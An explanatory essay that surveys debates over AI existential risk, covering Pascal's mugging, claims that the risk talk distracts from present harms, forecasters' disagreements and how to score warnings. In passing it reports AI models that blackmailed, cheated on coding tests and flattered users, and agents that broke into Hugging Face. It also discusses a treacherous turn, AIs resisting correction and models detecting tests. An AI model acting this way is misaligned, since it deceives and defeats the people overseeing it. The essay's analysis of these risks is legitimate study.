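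In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem affects any "reckless" theory, not only those that multiply probabilities by values. A reckless theory would give up any certain gain for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. The alternative is a "timid" theory, which also seems wrong because at some point it turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a minute drop in the chance of winning.

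Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* applies the problem of Pascal's mugging to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. His mugger robs a descendant of Pascal by citing research on such risks and on humanity's long-term potential. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the same objection to warnings about AI in their Noema magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than everything else. They say that people who really believed this would stop all AI research at once or even bomb data centres. Most AI researchers would refuse, so Richards and colleagues infer that they don't accept the reasoning.

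The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that the objection is beside the point because the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Hubinger's estimate is more than 10 per cent. Even the 0.38 per cent that forecasters gave for extinction by the end of the century is about one in 260, whereas Pascal's figure was one in 10 quadrillion. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against much smaller risks, with odds of one in a million. Price's example of a smaller risk that people take seriously is commercial aviation, which by his rough count has one serious accident in 10 million flights.

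Richards and colleagues would say the estimates are far too high. They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible, because AI depends on people for energy, chips and everything else. A superintelligence would have reason to preserve humans, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It would need a fully automated economy to do without humans, and it might need control of weapons of mass destruction to kill them. People could intervene at each step towards either.

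In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) agree that people can intervene before a superintelligence exists, above all by not building one. They are less confident in the later checkpoints. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets or trick people into giving it what it needed. The early checkpoints also work only if people are willing to stop at them, and several companies are trying to build a superintelligence.

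A high chance of catastrophe doesn't fully answer the charge, however. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that whether you are being mugged depends on how likely you are to make a difference. Suppose an asteroid has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to deflect it in return for your wallet. You are still being mugged, even though the danger is real and large. In the terms of the break-even rule, the product of p and r must not be tiny. A commenter on another version of the post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, replies that the worry disappears if many small actions together change the risk significantly. This makes the objection more troubling for one person deciding where to donate than for a government whose laws bind every company in the country.

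The objection works against anyone who argues from the size of the loss alone, for example by counting all possible future people and concluding that the probability hardly matters, but not against someone who can defend a probability of a few per cent and name a precaution that would help. But the word "claimed" is important in Price's reply, because a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a large prize. Price accepts that any practical answer must depend on the expertise of the people raising the concern, so their reliability matters a good deal.

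### Attention to present harms

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* Without denying that the risk existed, they argued that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent, and that people could start reducing them without a scientific breakthrough. They thought a malicious or careless person with an AI could probably do any harm that a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They also doubted that a society that neglects present harms would cope with later ones.

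Richards and colleagues add that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and some laws suited to a future superintelligence could interfere with others. For instance, restrictions on publishing AI models openly might help contain a rogue system, but they might also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

Lazar and two colleagues assumed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. They wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That assumption is now out of date. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", according to International Business Times' *Former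 Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The argument from urgency is much weaker against people who believe this, though there is more reason to ask why their companies carry on.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants to test whether talk of extinction distracts people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

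Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen:

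| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P-value is the chance of finding an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. Its P-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The only clear result in the table is in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI more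 capable of causing immediate harm.

Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were taking extinction literally. Perhaps many were not, or perhaps a scale that stops at 10 was too short to show the difference.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants could worry about both kinds of harm without giving anything up, while a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result counts against a simple distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes was also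 more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Evidence about institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They judge the charge of distraction largely unsupported, though they concede that there may be some trade-offs. They have a stake in the question, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The laws are public record, but nobody knows what legislators would have done if no one had mentioned extinction.

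There is little evidence that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. The objection still applies to the time and money that officials and researchers spend preparing for a superintelligence, which supporters of preparation should take into account.

### What the people who warn stand to gain

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, wrote in September 2026 that people should treat the industry's warnings with caution and not assume that it is the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading. Ioan Marc Jones's charge of criti-hype is one version of this suspicion, but the warnings could also benefit companies in ways other than advertising. A writer for The Wire Science observes that pointing to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from AI companies than dealing with the harms they already cause. Lazar and colleagues suspect that the regulations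 these companies propose would entrench the companies' power, and they warn against people who want to profit from bringing fire and "be trusted as the firefighters".

An essay in Prospect argues that the industry has gained the authority to set the terms of debate, because journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the essay that journalists believe insiders too readily, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Both kinds of insider agree that the technology is immensely powerful.

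A warning is harder to explain as marketing when it goes against the interests of the person giving it or their employer. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach their stock market listings. But Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job before his equity had vested, NDTV reported in September 2026. Hubinger kept his job, but he wrote in public that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the task of making an AI system do what its makers intend, and the lack of a plan for it would be a strange thing to advertise to investors.

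Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down risks. They cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, which alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would be unlikely to do that.

Making a sacrifice for a belief shows that a person is sincere, but the belief may still be wrong. Newport, one of the harshest critics of these companies, accepts that they are sincere and finds this alarming. He says that the more he talks to people connected with them, the more he believes that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives their irresponsible behaviour. Marks wrote that more senior Anthropic employees are generally more concerned. They may know more, but they may also own more shares or have joined because they were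 already worried.

Price thinks people assessing risks should ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. Price admits the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the system they were worried about, and nobody has yet designed a superintelligence.

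Critics of such warnings can have conflicts of interest too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google, one of the companies that strict regulation would hurt. That is no reason to dismiss his arguments about checkpoints, and Hubinger's arguments deserve the same treatment. But a conflict of interest is a good reason not to take a probability on trust, and to ask people with no stake in the company to examine the evidence behind it.

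### The academic literature

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed research on these dangers and were not impressed. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work on AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for work on "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 items, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

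They asked how the papers define AI and connect it to existential risk. Many define it by comparison with humans, using games, benchmarks or the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A considerable proportion also mention consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often assuming that machines will acquire them. The papers then slide from AI to a poorly defined notion of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks.

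Bareis and colleagues also looked at how the papers treat time and probability, and found numerical estimates throughout. One paper puts the chance of catastrophe at about 0.05 per cent if developers build on language models, while another proposes a cumulative 5 per cent as the minimum acceptable level of risk. In their view, such figures make speculation look precise and make authors look like "experts" who can calculate the future.

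Bareis and colleagues' last question was about the conditions a dangerous AI would need, such as chips, energy, investment and political support. Almost none of the papers discussed them. One exception is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limits on hardware and falling research productivity make an intelligence explosion doubtful. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in this literature are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible possibilities that policymakers should put first. The phrase refers to problems it would be nice to have instead of the actual ones.

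The review gives good reason to doubt that a large body of careful academic work supports the alarm. However, the reviewers acknowledge that their two databases do not cover every publication or every view in the field. They noticed that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. So do many of the people who worry about it, in books, preprints and company reports. The reviewers also included only papers mainly about existential risk, which probably excluded most experiments on how AI systems behave. They report their findings in words like "many" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader cannot tell how common each fault is.

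The search is also two years old. Chan and colleagues discuss computing power, training time and the supply of data at length in their 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion. One paper does not make up for gaps in the wider literature, but it is a counterexample to the complaint that nobody considers material limits.

The criticism about consciousness does not apply to the best version of the argument either. Swoboda and colleagues start that version from Russell's King Midas problem. An AI is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, and if it is much more capable than people, it may succeed. Each step can be disputed, but none requires the AI to feel or be aware of anything.

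Finally, the literature against existential risk is no more extensive. Swoboda and colleagues wrote their paper because they could find hardly any rigorous academic work making that case. The shortage of research is a reason to be less confident in either direction, but it doesn't support the reviewers' stronger conclusion that the danger is implausible, because weak arguments for a claim don't make it false.

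### Coxon, Hubinger and their critics

The exchange after Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 shows how easily people in these disagreements talk past each other. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

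Both men were talking about future systems. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* records that, in the same exchange, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now and that the worst current models could do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. These qualifications attracted much less attention than the warnings about human extinction. Pointing to the failings of today's chatbots therefore answers either man only if the critic can also show that those failings will last.

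The posts were also largely about what people believe. Coxon reported that the builders of AI are afraid, and Hubinger confirmed it. Many of their critics responded by explaining the fear. Marx compared it to the plot of a science fiction film, Hall raised the stock market listings, and Prospect's essayist said that the real counter-argument was about framing, not probabilities. All of this may be true whether superintelligence is dangerous or harmless.

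People who worry about AI also attribute their opponents' views to psychology. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of claims. Six speakers blamed delays in safety work on complacency and denial. On the other side, two thought that fiction and culture had conditioned people to fear AI, and one attributed the whole discussion to male status anxiety.

Hubinger's figure was little help, because he didn't explain how he reached it. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years could mean a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives in that time and a 20 per cent chance that it then kills everyone, or it could mean 12.5 per cent and 80 per cent. Newport would dispute the first probability, and a researcher optimistic about alignment would dispute the second. Until Hubinger gives the two separately, neither critic can tell how much they disagree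 with him.

Newport came closest to answering him. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence and that letting models improve themselves will not change this. In August, Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, but admitted that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". Newport's position will look better if AI systems do more and more of the research without speeding up progress, and worse if progress accelerates sharply.

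The two sides are closer on what to do. Newport compares OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a contest. He wants someone to intervene because he no longer expects these companies to act reasonably. Coxon wants American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A rule that made the companies follow ordinary safety procedures and concentrate on useful products would give Newport most of what he wants. Coxon would still ask what happens if a company follows every procedure and builds a superintelligence anyway.

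## What the absence of disaster so far shows

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that Coxon and Hubinger fear. Ioan Marc Jones counts the uneventful years against the people who gave earlier warnings, while others reply that people should expect a long quiet period before a rare disaster. How much the lack of a catastrophe should reassure people depends on how likely those who gave the warnings thought harm was and how soon they expected it.

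### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

In Kat Woods's parable, the boy shouts that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing, and decide that his probabilities are wrong and he is an alarmist. On the second day he hears rustling in the bushes and gives the same warning. Some villagers come, and those who stayed in bed feel smug when there is no wolf. The boy protests that he never said there was one. On the third day he hears noises that could be a wolf and says 5 per cent again, but nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all.

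Woods concludes that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and should not hold them much against those who raised them. She cites SARS and H1N1 flu, after which people dismissed pandemic warnings as alarmism until COVID-19 arrived. H1N1 is an awkward example because the World Health Organization declared it a pandemic in 2009, though it proved milder than many had feared.

If the boy is right that each alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, the chance that his first two are both false is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. The chance that his first 13 are all false is still just over half. The villagers therefore learned almost nothing about him from two false alarms. But Woods makes her lesson look easier than it is by sending the wolf on the third day. On average, the villagers would have to answer 20 alarms to meet a wolf, and they would have plenty of time to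 wonder whether the boy had made up the figure.

### The doctor and the rising dose

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, tells a story in which the danger grows. A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and his doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor then tells him not to go above 100 mg. He takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, ignoring the same advice each time, and is still fine. Convinced that the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

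The doctor said that some dose would kill the patient, that she didn't know which, and that it could be the next one. Alexander argues that such a warning isn't a failed prediction just because the patient survives a dose.

He admits that he made the patient's mistake himself. In 2024 he ignored claims that President Biden had dementia, because people had said the same in 2020 and 2022, and a good debate and a good speech had seemed to prove them wrong. He still thinks some of Biden's opponents were just repeating the accusation to see if people would believe it. But he puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4 per cent a year, so after two years without checking he should have assumed a chance of about 8 per cent, whoever was making the accusation.

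### How much a safe step should change anyone's mind

Bayesian updating means changing one's confidence in a claim according to how well it predicted what happened. Astral Codex Ten applies it to two theories about the war in Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon the United States gives Ukraine carries a 2 per cent chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon, and under the second, the chance is zero. Someone starts with 50 per cent confidence in each theory, and then a delivery passes without incident.

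A safe delivery has a 98 per cent chance if the first theory is true and a 100 per cent chance if the second is. Multiplying each starting confidence by the matching chance gives 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 for the first theory and 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 for the second. The new confidences must add up to 1, so we divide each result by their total. This makes the new confidence in the first theory 0.49/(0.49 + 0.50), or 49.5 per cent. A second safe delivery lowers it to 49.0 per cent and a third to 48.5 per cent.

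For a claimed danger of d per step, the confidence left after n safe steps is

(1 − d)ⁿ / ((1 − d)ⁿ + 1)

Someone who had claimed a danger of 50 per cent per step would do much worse:

| Claimed danger per step | After 1 safe step | After 3 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 46.2% | 26.4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

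Three safe steps are stronger evidence against a 50 per cent risk of disaster per step than a hundred safe steps are against a 2 per cent risk. "They have been wrong before" is therefore a good objection to someone who keeps saying that disaster is likely this year, and a poor one to someone who keeps saying that it is possible but unlikely.

Enough false alarms can justify ignoring a warning, even one that claims only a small chance of danger. Suppose the villagers start at even odds between Woods's boy being right that each alarm has a 5 per cent chance of a wolf and there being no wolves at all. The chance of a wolf at the first alarm is then 2.5 per cent. With Grace's costs, an alarm is worth answering if that chance is above 1 per cent, so the villagers should stop coming after 28 false alarms in a row, whereas Woods's villagers stopped after two.

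The even starting odds are an assumption, and safe steps do little to correct it. Someone who gave the 2 per cent theory only a 10 per cent chance of being true would still give it about 9.5 per cent after three safe steps, so a few years without disaster change the views of believers and sceptics very little.

### When the danger rises

In the calculations so far, every step is equally dangerous. The drug is different, because each dose is larger than the last. Suppose that one theory puts the danger at 1 per cent for the first step and doubles it each time, that the other theory says there is no danger, and that a person again starts at even odds:

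| Step | Danger if the theory is true | Confidence in the theory before the step | Overall danger of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 49.7% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4% | 49.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 8% | 48.2% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 16% | 46.1% | 7.4% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. After four safe steps, the person is slightly less confident in the theory than at the start, but the next step is about fifteen times as dangerous as the first. If the theory had predicted a constant danger of 2 per cent per step, four safe steps would have lowered the overall danger from 1 to 0.96 per cent.

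This explains how the patient can be right that his doctor's theory has lost some support and still be foolish to take the next dose. More safe steps would weaken the theory further. If the fifth and sixth were also safe, confidence in it would fall to 33 per cent. The seventh would carry a 64 per cent risk if the theory were true, and surviving it would cut confidence to 15 per cent. But the strongest evidence against the theory comes from surviving the steps that would be most likely to kill him if it were true, so he can get that evidence only by taking the risk.

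The person must also fix the schedule of risks beforehand. Suppose someone puts the danger at 16 per cent at each of the four steps, then explains afterwards that it was really 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent. The original claims were much bolder, so confidence in that person should be about 33 per cent, rather than the 46 per cent that the revised figures would give.

### Yearly predictions of dictatorship

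Alexander asks whether his argument would excuse anyone who keeps predicting disaster. He invents a character called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. She keeps making this prediction even after they win and it does not happen.

He does not think the doctor's excuse applies to her. Any drug, and even water, is toxic in a large enough dose, and the chance of harm grows with the dose. Nothing similar guarantees that a party will eventually overthrow democracy, or that the chance grows with each election. A listener should assume a fixed chance per term and change it only if new evidence turns up.

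Penny's word can be evidence if she seems to know something. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a listener who puts the chance of a dictatorship at 0.00001 per cent, hears Penny say 90 per cent, and decides they are equally likely to be right, so moves to 45 per cent. After three elections without a dictatorship, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09 per cent. If Penny had said 2 per cent, those three elections would have given the listener little reason to stop trusting her.

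Penny and the doctor update in the same way, but the doctor has separate grounds for thinking that the next step is worse than the last. Penny could argue that each term in office weakens the courts a little more, so the danger is rising, but she would need evidence about the courts.

### Whether the danger from AI is rising

Alexander thinks AI is like the drug. He would be surprised if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500, so he thinks the only question is when it becomes dangerous. He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test very large AI models for safety. He thinks the bill's opponents were reasoning like the patient. According to him, they said that worried people had panicked over models trained with 10²³ calculations and then over models trained with 10²⁴, that all of these models had turned out to be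 safe, and that the same people were now panicking over 10²⁵.

If AI is like the drug, counting years without a disaster is the wrong way to judge its safety. A patient who takes 500 mg for a decade learns nothing about the effects of 1,000 mg. Similarly, the decades in which AI could barely hold a conversation are poor evidence about superintelligence. Only the recent steps, when developers made their systems much more capable, are informative.

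Alexander has good reason to say that AI will become powerful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have already gone beyond his hacking example. But losing control of AI is a different danger, which grows only if AI's abilities grow faster than people's ability to control it. Technologies don't always become more dangerous as they advance. Aeroplanes, for example, became much safer during the twentieth century even as they became much faster and larger.

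Three founders of the AI company Mechanize think AI is developing in the same way. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, without discovering a general solution to alignment. The three founders expect this to keep working because there is a wide range between a powerless AI and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily wipe out humanity either. AI systems in the middle would misbehave in ways that people could see and survive, as if the patient in Alexander's story felt ill at 500 mg.

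Nick Bostrom anticipated this argument in *Superintelligence*. He imagined a period in which AI systems get safer as they get smarter and events repeatedly prove the alarmists wrong, and then a point where getting smarter makes them more dangerous. He called this the treacherous turn. It could happen because an AI pretended to cooperate while it was weak, but it could also happen without any pretence. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might do so by being useful, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

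The first version fits today's systems poorly, since they are not good at following secret long-term plans. The second version is harder to dismiss, because such an AI would have behaved well throughout. Improving behaviour is to be expected both if AI will stay safe and if a treacherous turn is coming, so it is weaker evidence of safety than Barnett and colleagues suppose.

AI therefore meets Alexander's condition for harms that need only power, such as attacks on computer systems. People disagree about whether the danger of loss of control is rising, but a person doesn't have to be convinced that it is to be concerned. Someone who gave the doubling theory only a 10 per cent chance at the start would still give it about 9 per cent after four safe steps. They would put the danger of the fifth step at 1.4 per cent, up from 0.1 per cent for the first.

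### Whether anything could refute the warnings

If safe steps barely count as evidence against a theory, a critic may reasonably ask what would. Barnett and colleagues put this question to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book claims that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will develop motives alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are strong enough. Barnett and colleagues ask only for predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and say that without any the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

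Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies repeatedly trained these systems to sound friendly, so sounding friendly is little evidence of their motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everybody, but nobody would think so without specific evidence.

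The cookies are good evidence against the claim that present chatbots are secretly murderous, but weaker evidence about future systems. People have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned them and almost never did. But in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. points out that no existing AI model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing, and that the leading systems can probably detect when someone is testing them.

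If an AI would behave well at this stage whether or not its motives were good, its good behaviour is not evidence either way. It therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but they must support their view with an argument about how training works. They compare training to evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream, something nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can affect behaviour only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, and so should give developers much more of what they train for. One reader of the essay replied that developers make all those adjustments with a simple rule and a rough measure of success, so they have much less control than the number of connections suggests.

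Critics say the warnings can't be falsified, and some defenders reply that this applies equally to both sides. People who warned about superintelligence also predicted that AI would become powerful and general. Many others doubted that prediction, and events could have proved it wrong. The remaining disagreement is with people who expect equally powerful AI but think it will turn out well. If the two groups expect to see the same things until the outcome is clear, neither can test its view against the other's.

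A theory that is compatible with any outcome still loses ground when a rival theory correctly predicts what happens. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares would have thought friendly and unfriendly chatbots equally likely at this stage, while an optimist gave friendly ones a 90 per cent chance. If friendly chatbots then appear, someone who began with even odds between the two theories should lower their confidence in the pessimistic one to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 per cent. This does not refute the pessimistic theory, but the optimist deserves some credit for making the riskier prediction.

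Yudkowsky has also argued that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, someone playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can foresee that it will win. Critics answer that chess has fixed rules and a single opponent trying to win, while nobody knows whether the arrival of superintelligence will resemble a contest. They also note that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say beforehand where it will appear in the sky.

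Yudkowsky and Soares do cite current systems. Their online appendix lists models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks, and flattered users or drove them into delusions, as well as xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this behaviour looks just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that all of it is human, including Grok's, since Hitler was human. S.K. counters that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is hardly human, and that humanlike drives would be little comfort anyway, since so many Germans came to support the Nazis.

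Yudkowsky and Soares use the list to support their theory, so they accept that the behaviour of weak systems is evidence. That applies to good behaviour as well as bad. If cases like those on the list became steadily rarer as AI grew more capable, they would have to count that against their theory.

The objection that predictions of AI disaster are hard to test is strongest against people who are nearly certain of disaster. A claim can be hard to test and still be true, but a person who cannot test it should not be almost sure of it, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves little room for doubt. Someone who puts the danger at a few per cent, and admits that this is a judgement, is claiming much less and needs less evidence.

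### Observations that would change minds

Both sides have made some claims that evidence could count against, though neither has published a clear list of what would change its mind. Barnett and colleagues would have to reconsider if people caught AI systems plotting against them in ordinary use, if researchers found alien motives in models trained by present methods, or if AI went straight from being too weak to resist control to being unstoppable.

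Barnett and colleagues describe a steady gain in controllability. About eight months after they published their essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the gain was less steady than it looked. But the break-in was also the kind of visible, survivable failure that Barnett and colleagues expected in the middle of the range.

Another reader of Barnett and colleagues complained that sceptics dismiss researchers' examples of dangerous behaviour as artificial. That complaint is fair unless the sceptics say in advance what kind of example they would accept. In the Hugging Face example, at least the target was real.

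People who think the danger will appear once AI becomes good at pursuing long-term goals could accept one clear test. If systems that work on their own for months at a time stay easy to correct and shut down, these people should worry less. Many of them fear this test would come too late, because a system capable enough to pass it might also be capable enough to cause a disaster if it failed. That may be true, but it leaves sceptics with nothing to check in the meantime, so it would help if people who hold this view also named a smaller, earlier test.

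For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 per cent. To raise a sceptic's estimate to 20 per cent, an observation would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

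Years without a catastrophe will not close that gap. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.3 per cent a year. After ten years without one, someone who held that view should still put the chance for the remaining 65 years at nearly 18 per cent, and the estimate would fall only because less time was left. Few people expect an even spread, but those who expect most of the danger to come later would learn even less from the first ten years.

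### Scoring the people who warn

Katja Grace thinks people who warn of dangers should be judged on their full record. She accepts that this is difficult when the events are unlikely, because nobody wants to give alarmists an excuse to raise any number of alarms. She proposes collecting many forecasts from each person or movement and scoring them properly. She calls the current habit of denouncing anyone whose feared event did not occur "insane".

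The choice of score matters a good deal for rare events. A common one is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts, so that lower is better. Suppose the boy says 5 per cent on twenty nights, and a wolf comes on one of them. His score is

(19 × 0.05² + 0.95²)/20 = 0.0475

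A villager who said every night that there was no chance of a wolf scores 1/20, or 0.05. The boy's score is only slightly better, even though he was exactly right about the danger and the village would have lost its flock by following the villager's advice. Until the wolf arrives, the villager's score is perfect and therefore better than the boy's.

A logarithmic score separates the boy and the villager better. It depends on the product of the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened each night. The villager gave the wolf no chance, so his product is zero and will stay zero however well he forecasts afterwards. A more careful villager who said 0.1 per cent every night would avoid a zero, but the boy's product would be about 19 times hers. Bayesian updating gives the same ratio, so someone who began with equal trust in the boy and the careful villager should now favour the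 boy by about 19 to 1.

A forecast can be scored if it names an event, a period and a probability, along with any human action it depends on. "There will be a wolf one day" has no date, so it can never be proved wrong, and a warner who wanted to protect a reputation would be tempted to make only forecasts of this kind. If a boy says there is a 30 per cent chance of losing the flock unless someone mends the fence, and the villagers mend it and the sheep survive, he has not made a mistake.

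The record must also be complete, because a selection of someone's best or worst predictions can make almost anyone look wise or foolish. People who said there was nothing to worry about should be scored on the same questions as people who gave warnings. Even then, a record of a few alarms would prove little. If the boy's 5 per cent estimate were exactly right, the chance of an unbroken run of false alarms would not fall below one in 20 until the 59th.

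If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Betting on extinction is also awkward, because a winner could not collect. When readers of Barnett and colleagues tried to arrange a wager, one suggested that the sceptic pay 1,000 dollars at once and receive 2,000 plus interest in 2035 if the world was still in order. Those terms suit anyone who thinks there is a better than even chance that by then everyone will be dead or money will no longer matter. But the sceptic assumed a 25 per cent chance that the other person would not pay and wanted a larger return to cover it, so the terms would partly have reflected how far the sceptic trusted a stranger to pay.

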